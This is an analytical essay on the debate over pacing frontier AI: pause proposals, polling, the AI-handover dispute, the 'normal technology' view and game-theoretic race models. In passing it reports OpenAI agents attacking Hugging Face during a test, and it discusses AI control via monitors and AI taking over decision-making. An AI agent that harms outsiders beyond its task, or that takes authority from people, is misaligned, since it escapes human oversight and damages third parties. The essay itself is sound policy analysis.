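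A bigger practical problem is that the condition limits a slowdown to the length of the lead, and making AI safe might take longer. If it takes 18 months and American companies lead by six, they would have to resume development a year too early or let China overtake them. An agreement with China could remove this dilemma, so Amodei's plan depends heavily on reaching one, which is its hardest step. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, doubts that calling China a "grave danger" will help bring about such an agreement.

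Defenders of slowing down reply that the United States may have more time than its lead over China suggests. *America First* argues that if Chinese developers depend on copying the public capabilities of American models, they will slow down when American releases do. American companies could then slow together and keep their lead. The essay calls this speculation and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release comes from American models. thezvi also thinks the United States has a larger lead than Amodei allows for and has other ways to restrain China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, since if he would not, China is not his main reason for opposing one.

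### What the public and politicians want

The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 signatures for its statement on 22 October 2025, the day it was released. Signatures show that a cause has committed supporters, but a poll better shows how common a view is. A reader commenting on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the statement, quoted poll results from that month. In those results, 64% of people thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo, described in the results as fast, unregulated development.

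The wording limits what we can conclude from these figures. People could agree with the first view whether they expect proof of safety within two years or think proof is impossible, so 64% is not the share who want a long ban. The second view combines fast development with a lack of regulation, so someone who wants fast development with a few rules might reject it. Support for a halt could also fall if a poll mentioned possible downsides, such as delayed medical treatments or a Chinese lead. People who tell a pollster they favour a halt may not care enough to change their vote.

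Even so, the figures make it hard to claim that the public has approved the current course. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AGI at all. Amodei wants society to have a say in how people use the technology, but Lovely thinks he has already made the more important decision for everyone else. The superintelligence statement's condition of "strong public buy-in" gives the public a veto, but the statement doesn't specify whether that means a poll, a referendum or a legislative vote.

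Industry leaders received Amodei's essay more warmly than President Trump did. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman's and Musk's replies were not full endorsements, since Musk named no policy and Altman committed only to the evaluators. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown.

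In Congress, the Sanders and Casar bill would halt the largest training runs until federal reviews begin. Democrats don't agree on how far to go. *AI Tech Brief* reports that, at a hearing in June, a senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee called for a freeze on building data centres. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a moderate Democrat, says the country must "keep building the infrastructure that allows us to lead". A freeze on building data centres would also be a blunt way to control the pace of AI development, because it would affect ordinary computing services while companies kept training models in existing data centres.

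Many senior Democrats privately preferred to wait for the next Congress before proposing a law on frontier AI, because they expected to control the House. They have since won both chambers, which will soon remove that reason for waiting, though Trump could still veto a bill. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has pointed to another obstacle, telling his colleagues not to let "the AI money" silence them.

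### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The case for slowing down is partly that people should keep making the decisions. If AI systems do research faster than people can review it, people may lose control of the research without deciding to give it up.

On 25 November 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios claimed that some employees associated with Amodei expect people to hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed the report and said that Amodei has consistently supported human oversight.

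Anthropic's rivals had already taken positions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that a cure for cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control" would be "a terrible sales pitch". As competitors, both men had commercial reasons to set themselves apart from Anthropic, which had listed its shares a week before the dispute.

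Amodei replied the same day that turning over governance to AI is "a terrible idea". He argued that the case against autocracy applies equally to rule by AI, even if an AI government made better decisions. He distinguished governing from specific tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he sees large benefits in letting AI do more. He also wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

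Some earlier evidence complicates his denial. According to The Straits Times, he said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. This fits his distinction, since a medical decision is a task. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to humans, but predicting this doesn't mean he endorsed it. Lovely mentions an Anthropic slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide is several years old and doesn't show what Amodei thinks now.

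The distinction between tasks and government may be hard to maintain. A minister who approves every recommendation from an AI adviser is still formally in charge, but the adviser has most of the influence. thezvi believes Amodei's denial but argues that none of the companies has a convincing plan for keeping people in control of superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using trusted AI systems to monitor less trusted ones. According to thezvi, even this plan would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. thezvi concludes that the only sound way to avoid a handover is not to build superintelligence.

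### Enforcement and lost benefits

Opponents of a slowdown say that nobody could enforce it. Each company may prefer that all of them slow down rather than none, yet still gain by speeding up while the others wait. A company that expects its rivals to cheat will therefore keep going too.

The law can change those incentives within one country. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to pace frontier development. The companies are few and depend on large data centres that are hard to hide. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions whether coordination is as difficult as people assume, since several of those supposedly trapped in the race themselves say that AI is a huge and imminent risk. An agreement among them would help, but it would not bind a newcomer or a foreign government, and an international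 limit would need much stronger verification.

A slowdown could also delay benefits that save lives. Amodei takes this objection seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

If, for example, faster AI progress would bring treatments that save a million lives a year, a slowdown that delayed them by one year would lose a million lives. But if the slowdown also reduced the chance of human extinction by 1 in 1,000, it would save about eight million lives in expectation, because about eight billion people are alive. The slowdown would be worthwhile if it reduced that chance by more than 1 in 8,000.

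These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure such a small change in the risk of extinction. A slowdown might even raise the risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead. But the calculation shows that a large loss of benefits is not enough to rule out a slowdown. Supporters of a ban add that it would still allow useful AI tools, which the Future of Life Institute argues could help solve major problems. The loss to medicine would then depend on whether the best treatments require superintelligence or could come from narrower systems.

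### Collusion and concentrated power

Competition law normally prohibits rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers get less choice and pay higher prices. An agreement between AI companies to delay better models could look like one of these prohibited agreements. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that American antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that even the fear of an investigation may discourage companies from sharing safety information or testing models together, and explores how policy could allow such collaboration without abandoning competition law's core principles.

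A limit set by the government would avoid the need for a private deal, but it could still favour the companies that helped design it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" based on fear-mongering, meaning that it used talk of danger to get rules that suited it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their warnings. But sincere people can still propose rules that help their company, and a limit that froze today's ranking would benefit whoever was at the top. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would be less open to this complaint, because smaller companies could keep catching up.

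The remaining objection is that a body with the power to stop training runs could favour its friends or keep the strongest systems for itself. thezvi accepts that pacing gives some group of people a way to steer part of humanity's future, and thinks this is a reason to design the mechanism carefully. Amodei told CBS, in an interview quoted by Lovely, that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He suggested joint oversight by several elected governments, but said it would take years to arrange.

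Leaving development alone also concentrates power, because a handful of companies decide how fast to proceed. A legislature could reduce the danger from both the companies and a regulator by letting the regulator stop training runs but not use the models. Companies could appeal to a court, and the regulator's power would expire unless legislators renewed it. These limits would be harder to maintain in an international body, since its strongest members could ignore rulings against them.

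## The case for treating AI as an ordinary technology

A power to stop training runs matters most if a new model could cause a disaster or give one country a lasting advantage soon after its developer finishes it. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who argued that AGI is not a milestone, think AI has its main effects only once people put it to use. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect it to transform society over decades, and believe people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

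Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) accept that a "normal" technology can have major and unpredictable effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that nobody foresaw some of the effects of cars and social media, and that AI companions have already surprised most observers. Mounk still questioned the word in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, telling Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity feels fairly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay describes what they consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities, so it leaves open how much a government should spend on guarding against worse outcomes.

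### How a new ability reaches the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's development and spread into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Early users try the products, perhaps to make simple apps. Eventually, organisations, habits and laws adapt to them. In World Bank slides with the same title, Narayanan adds that we can't tell from tests of a model whether a product built on it is useful.

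Each stage can go only so fast, and the slowest ones often have little to do with AI. As an illustration, suppose a company needs five years to find a promising drug and eight years to test it and get it approved. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the total falls from 13 years to eight and a half, a reduction of about a third. Even an instant search would leave the eight years of testing and approval, because a better model can't speed up a trial in which doctors have to wait to see whether patients relapse.

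Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because an AI system can improve its own design without removing the obstacles outside it. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively.

Under their framework, a short lead in AI is also less valuable. The framework draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain economic power more by spreading a technology widely than by inventing it first. On this view, a six-month American lead in models may matter less than how well American hospitals and factories use the previous model.

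*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes most of this. The group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. The paper rejects six of the essay's claims, including slow diffusion and strict speed limits on progress. One reason to doubt that diffusion will be slow is that a new company can build itself around AI agents, with no old departments to reorganise. It would still need clinical trials to sell a drug, but it could sell software or trade shares almost immediately.

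### Resilience instead of restriction

Slow diffusion gives workers time to adjust but doesn't slow down criminals. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts the ordinary-technology argument about jobs but rejects the one about safety. He thinks AI's unforeseen abilities justify "extraordinary" rules on what companies can sell.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

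Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is software security. For years, free automated tools have found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and made the tools a standard part of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful and that 15-year-olds could once take down leading shopping sites.

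They want governments to support AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. They also want rewards for people who report flaws to cover more than tech companies' products. To prevent biological attacks, they would screen synthetic biology orders, track access to dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

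People who see AI as an ordinary technology are sceptical of attempts to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. A government that relied on restriction would have to control open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps where researchers could work. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could still defeat all these controls.

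Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out every restriction, but they want a stronger justification for any that targets harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. California's SB 53 acts early and puts duties on developers, but it went through the legislature and mostly requires disclosure. By their standards, it should need much less justification than an emergency order blocking a release. They also regard chip export controls as modest and think testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

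The biggest weakness of this plan is that resilience depends on the same institutions that are slow to adopt AI. A hospital that needs years to adopt a useful AI system may also need years to replace software that AI can break into. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government is bad at passing laws, allocating money and coordinating agencies to build resilience. They respond that the government should get better at this, because restrictions would gain only a few months.

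They are also confident about systems that misbehave without a human attacker, and write in their guide that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The Hugging Face attack shows that control can be harder in practice, even for one of the best-funded developers, though better security might have prevented the attack.

### Mueller's case for markets and trade

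Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, rejects two starting points for AI policy, the fear that AI might escape human control and the belief that it will decide a contest with China. In an August post for the Internet Governance Project (2026), he argues that these two narratives have driven AI policy for four years and contradict each other, because the first implies that countries should slow down together and the second that the United States should speed up alone.

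Mueller thinks the Trump administration tried to do both in June 2026. It promised not to require permission for new models, and ten days later it restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's. He also finds it incoherent for Anthropic to support an international effort to pace AI development, which would need China's cooperation, while trying to deny China advanced chips.

Mueller instead sees AI as one part of a global digital economy. Semiconductors are the third most traded product in the world, after oil and cars, and their supply chain runs through South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and China. Customers choose between American and Chinese models. Since the costs and benefits don't follow national borders, Mueller doubts that the competition is really national. He would let markets discipline AI as they do other industries.

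A government that wants both the fastest possible progress and a slowdown contradicts itself. That charge is weaker against Amodei, who wants a lead so that American companies have room to slow down. Rivals can also negotiate while restricting trade. During the Cold War, the United States worked with its allies to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviets.

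Mueller's account of how people buy and use AI is more convincing than his reliance on markets to govern it. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face as an outsider, not as a customer, and competition for customers does little to protect outsiders from accidents. Ordinary industries have liability law and safety regulation for that purpose, so governments that treated AI the same way would still have decisions to make.

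### Whether AGI talk serves the companies

Other critics think companies benefit from talking about AGI, including its dangers. *AGI Hype*, a forum post, makes the argument by comparing four cases:

| | Policy concentrates on today's AI | Policy concentrates on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | Effect on the industry unclear | Effect on the industry unclear |
| AGI does not arrive | Rules limit the industry's power | The industry profits under loose rules |

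The only clear difference is in the bottom row, where companies do better if legislators have concentrated on AGI, so they would gain from drawing attention away from copyright, transparency and concentrated power. The post concedes that an incentive doesn't prove a motive. It also assumes that rules aimed at AGI impose little burden if AGI never comes, but the frontier laws in Europe and Illinois already impose audits or fines for existing models. A commenter added that choosing policies because hype benefits Altman would be a serious mistake if AGI is close.

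In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) examines statements and documents from leading figures in AGI. The paper separates their uncertainties about the technology, such as what AGI is, what it is for and when it will come, from those about its consequences, such as its effects on government, the economy and human survival. Belsunces Gonçalves concludes that promises about a distant, undefined future can attract investment for much longer than ordinary hype because they are almost impossible to check now. The paper also concludes that these promises make private companies look like the natural guardians of the future and make regulation look obsolete.

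The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how the statements affected investors or legislators. Its argument also applies better to promises of a transformed civilisation than to claims about present systems. Outsiders can check whether a model breaks into a simulated network, and METR and Redwood Research have investigated a real attack.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps: MIRI's warning about superintelligence, the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. For each text, it examines the future described, the view of society, the role given to science, and how much people can still change.

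Oldenburg and Papyshev find that MIRI puts survival first and wants global limits, Andreessen puts growth first and treats regulation as an obstacle, and DAIR puts justice first and would refuse harmful systems even if they work. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three treat the course of AI as largely fixed, which makes moderate policies harder to see. Their own reading of DAIR doesn't fit this claim well, because DAIR says people can reshape or reject AI. An analysis of three texts also can't show what legislators believe.

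Not everyone who focuses on present harms welcomes the ordinary-technology view. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) objects to calling AI "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor chose the word to oppose talk of superintelligence, but a school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor could take it to mean that refusing is no longer an option.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which worried participants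 more throughout. Hoes, quoted by the University of Zurich, concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

The experiments are strong evidence against one version of the distraction argument. But they didn't test legislators or regulators, and a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can pass two laws. Unfinished technical standards explain why the EU postponed its rules on AI in hiring and credit, though the delay looks like distraction because the EU enforced its frontier rules on time.

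### Adoption and capability in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against counting access to AI as use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but their uses included transcribing notes. Only about 12% used it to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

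The figures for 2026 show AI use spreading faster than results. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Their findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in June that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't.

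The wider economy also looked normal in the spring. Thompson noted average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising pay and employment even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But averages can hide losses, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

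Adoption by large companies isn't especially slow, either. If the share of them scaling up agents kept rising by 13 percentage points a year, it would reach 100% in less than five years. Late adopters usually take longer, and a company can use agents widely without reorganising its work, but it is far from certain that the process will take "decades".

Capabilities grew much faster. According to ARC Prize, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% when the test came out in March to 62.7% in September. This result is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's framework, which predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their views. Their thesis is therefore hard to test with benchmarks, which makes their more specific predictions valuable.

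One of those predictions is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, so the prediction may still hold. But the result weakens the reasoning behind it, which was that people are already close to the limit of what is possible at such tasks.

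The claim that institutions have time to adapt is weakest in security, where new models have improved faster than the earlier trend and attackers can use them immediately. It is stronger for medicine, law and most office work, where the benefits depend on organisations changing.

### Common ground with AI 2027

Narayanan and Kapoor have paid more attention to recursive self-improvement since their first essay. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement might cause. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study recursive self-improvement in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also criticise people who use bottlenecks as an excuse to preserve the status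 quo, and would rather ask, for example, how to make drug trials faster.

Researchers who see AI as an ordinary technology think it is improving much faster at tasks whose answers are easy to check than at open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out AI research projects, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Anthropic's report that Claude writes most of its code is compatible with this view, because programmers can run code to see whether it works. But the research test covered only two cases, and a newer model might do better.

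A year earlier, they had found a surprising amount of agreement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. Their joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, makes 11 points. Both sides expect AI to remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. Both also accept that if companies develop and deploy such systems within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

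| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Authors of AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What would produce strong AGI? | A long process of learning from real-world use | Rapid progress after AI automates AI research |
| What would limit self-improving AI? | Outside constraints, such as a lack of real-world data | Little that prevents an explosive acceleration |
| Can people control very advanced AI without solving alignment? | Other controls can help manage it | Those controls will probably fail as AI becomes superhuman |

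The two sides agree that alignment remains unsolved and that today's AI must not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also support independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. People who put safeguards first want many of the same measures, so a legislature could adopt those without deciding whether AI is an ordinary technology.

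Both sides also think that rapid AI improvement inside a company would be dangerous if it happened in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor usually look for AI's effects in the wider economy, where secret improvement might not show up. They therefore have a reason to want inspectors inside frontier companies, even though they expect those inspectors to find slower progress than AI 2027 predicts.

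## Whether competition makes developers less careful

An inspector can check a company's precautions, but the company's rivals affect how careful it wants to be. People who want a long American lead and people who want a slowdown both argue that developers take more risks in a close race. Researchers have used game theory to work out when this would happen, and the conduct of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 offers a rough test.

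### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

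A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The value of μ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, the teams' capabilities usually differ so much that abandoning every precaution, which adds at most 1 to a team's score, doesn't change who wins. If μ is 0.1, the less careful team nearly always wins.

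### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, every team faces the same choice, and they settle on a level of safety that none can gain by changing alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

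To find that level, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting an equally careful rival win, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The team has no reason to move when the two are equal:

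se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it has less reason to worry about whether its own AI would be safe.

Both teams in the two-team race would be better off if a law required complete safety. At a safety level of 0.5, each team has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. Under the law, each would still win half the time, but its expected payoff would double to 0.5. Without enforcement, neither team would stay at complete safety, because either could do slightly better by cutting its safety to about 0.8.

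### When the leader knows its lead

AI companies publish benchmark results, so they know something about each other's capabilities. In the version of the model where every team knows the capabilities of all the teams, the second most capable team can win only by cutting its safety enough to cancel the leader's advantage.

If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of s, the follower must choose a level just below s − Δ to win, and winning is then worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the follower, so it gives up if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), that is, if s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e and still win, or complete safety if its lead is at least e.

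When enmity (e) is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety of 0.2. Safety rises to 0.4 if enmity falls to 0.5 or if the lead grows to 0.4, so halving enmity increases safety as much as doubling the lead. Amodei's condition, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, resembles this rule but leaves out enmity.

The model measures a lead in units of risk, not months, so a follower could cancel a lead of 0.2 by accepting an extra 20 percentage points of risk. Applying the formula to the United States and China would require knowing how much speed a developer gains by skipping a safety test, which probably varies from test to test.

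Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability. Each team then chooses a safety level of c/(ne − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the largest risks. The table uses their formulas for the chance of disaster, with μ = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
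| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest in every column when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here, although it can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them.

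In the model, the harmful information is about capability, so the result about information need not count against audits and outside evaluators. An evaluator who confirms that a rival is keeping its safety promises reveals how careful the rival is, and that could make it easier for both developers to be careful.

### Luck, and accidents by the loser

In the 2013 model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

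exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 0, the result is a coin toss and nobody gains by cutting corners. A state with a score 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e, as in the earlier model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to change the winner. Luck also changes the effect of information. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6, and was safer at lower values. The 2013 warning about information in very hostile races therefore applies mainly when small advantages nearly always decide the outcome.

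Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was feasible, and the United States put far more money into it. The United States went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere.

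Secrecy made a later race worse. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time it learned the actual numbers in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. These cases show how the model could work, but they don't test it, since the researchers picked them as illustrations and concede that decisiveness is hard to measure.

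AI could be a decisive race, because developers have improved models fairly predictably by adding computing power. But luck still matters in the search for new methods, and a company that finds one may overtake a richer rival.

Emery-Xu and colleagues make a second change to the model, which matters more for AI. They let both sides affect the overall risk, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. A company can cause an accident without winning, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In the changed model, each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. If both affect the risk equally, the two teams that chose a safety of 0.5 in the first example would choose 0.25.

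### Desperate followers and safer technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a longer lead is not always safer, although the formula Δ/e suggests that it is. In the paper's model, two states learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. A follower can therefore win before it catches up, if it is willing to deploy a version it barely understands.

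The follower waits if it is only moderately hostile, or so far behind that a gamble would probably fail, and the leader's advantage then keeps the race relatively safe. But a very hostile follower with reasonably effective technology will gamble, and the leader may rush to finish before the follower causes a disaster. In that case the risk falls if the follower catches up, because the follower can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

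A longer American lead could therefore make Chinese developers more cautious or more reckless, depending on how much China's leaders feared losing and what they could do with their second-best systems. Chip controls that left China slightly behind and very worried might be more dangerous than a tie. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the model as a reason to adjust the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), two of them study a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

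The draft also explains how safety research can increase risk. People sometimes respond to a safer product by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and each attempt to deploy the most powerful version has some chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is below about 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage. Between about 17% and 20%, the follower holds back while it is behind. Above 20%, the leader holds back as well, and both states use a safer version if the follower catches up.

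Suppose researchers reduce the chance of disaster per attempt from 21% to 16%. Each attempt is safer, but both states now make attempts they would have avoided before. On the draft's assumptions, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. If researchers then reduced the risk per attempt to 5%, the overall risk would fall, because the states were already deploying their most powerful version and could not become less cautious.

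Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when people have been holding back a technology and the research makes it just safe enough to use. Research on AI models that companies already sell is less likely to backfire. In the model, safety research is also more useful when states are very hostile to each other, since they deploy their most dangerous technology sooner anyway.

These models fit governments competing for a weapon better than companies competing for customers. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. She found that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has uses across the economy. A company that comes second can still sell its AI models and try again, so it has less reason to gamble than a state that expects to lose its security. But a company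 that stays behind for long may go bankrupt, which would give it more reason to gamble.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company weakening a safety promise because of its rivals. In 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

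Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

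Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced a fixed trigger with more flexible responses. It includes a safety roadmap, risk reports, external review and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule in the 2013 model, where the leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

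Anthropic argues in the policy, which PC Gamer quotes, that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. The 2013 model supports this argument only under some conditions.

The two teams that don't know their capabilities would each choose a safety level of 0.5. If one credibly commits to complete safety, the other no longer has to cut as many corners to win. Its best choice rises to about 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case, but these results follow from their assumptions.

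Anthropic's argument is stronger if its rival is reckless whatever Anthropic does. Suppose the rival always chooses a safety level of 0.2 and Anthropic raises its own from 0.8 to 1. The chance of disaster then rises slightly, from about 75% to 78%, because the rival wins more often. Whether a pledge by one developer helps therefore depends on whether its rivals respond to it and how much less careful they already were.

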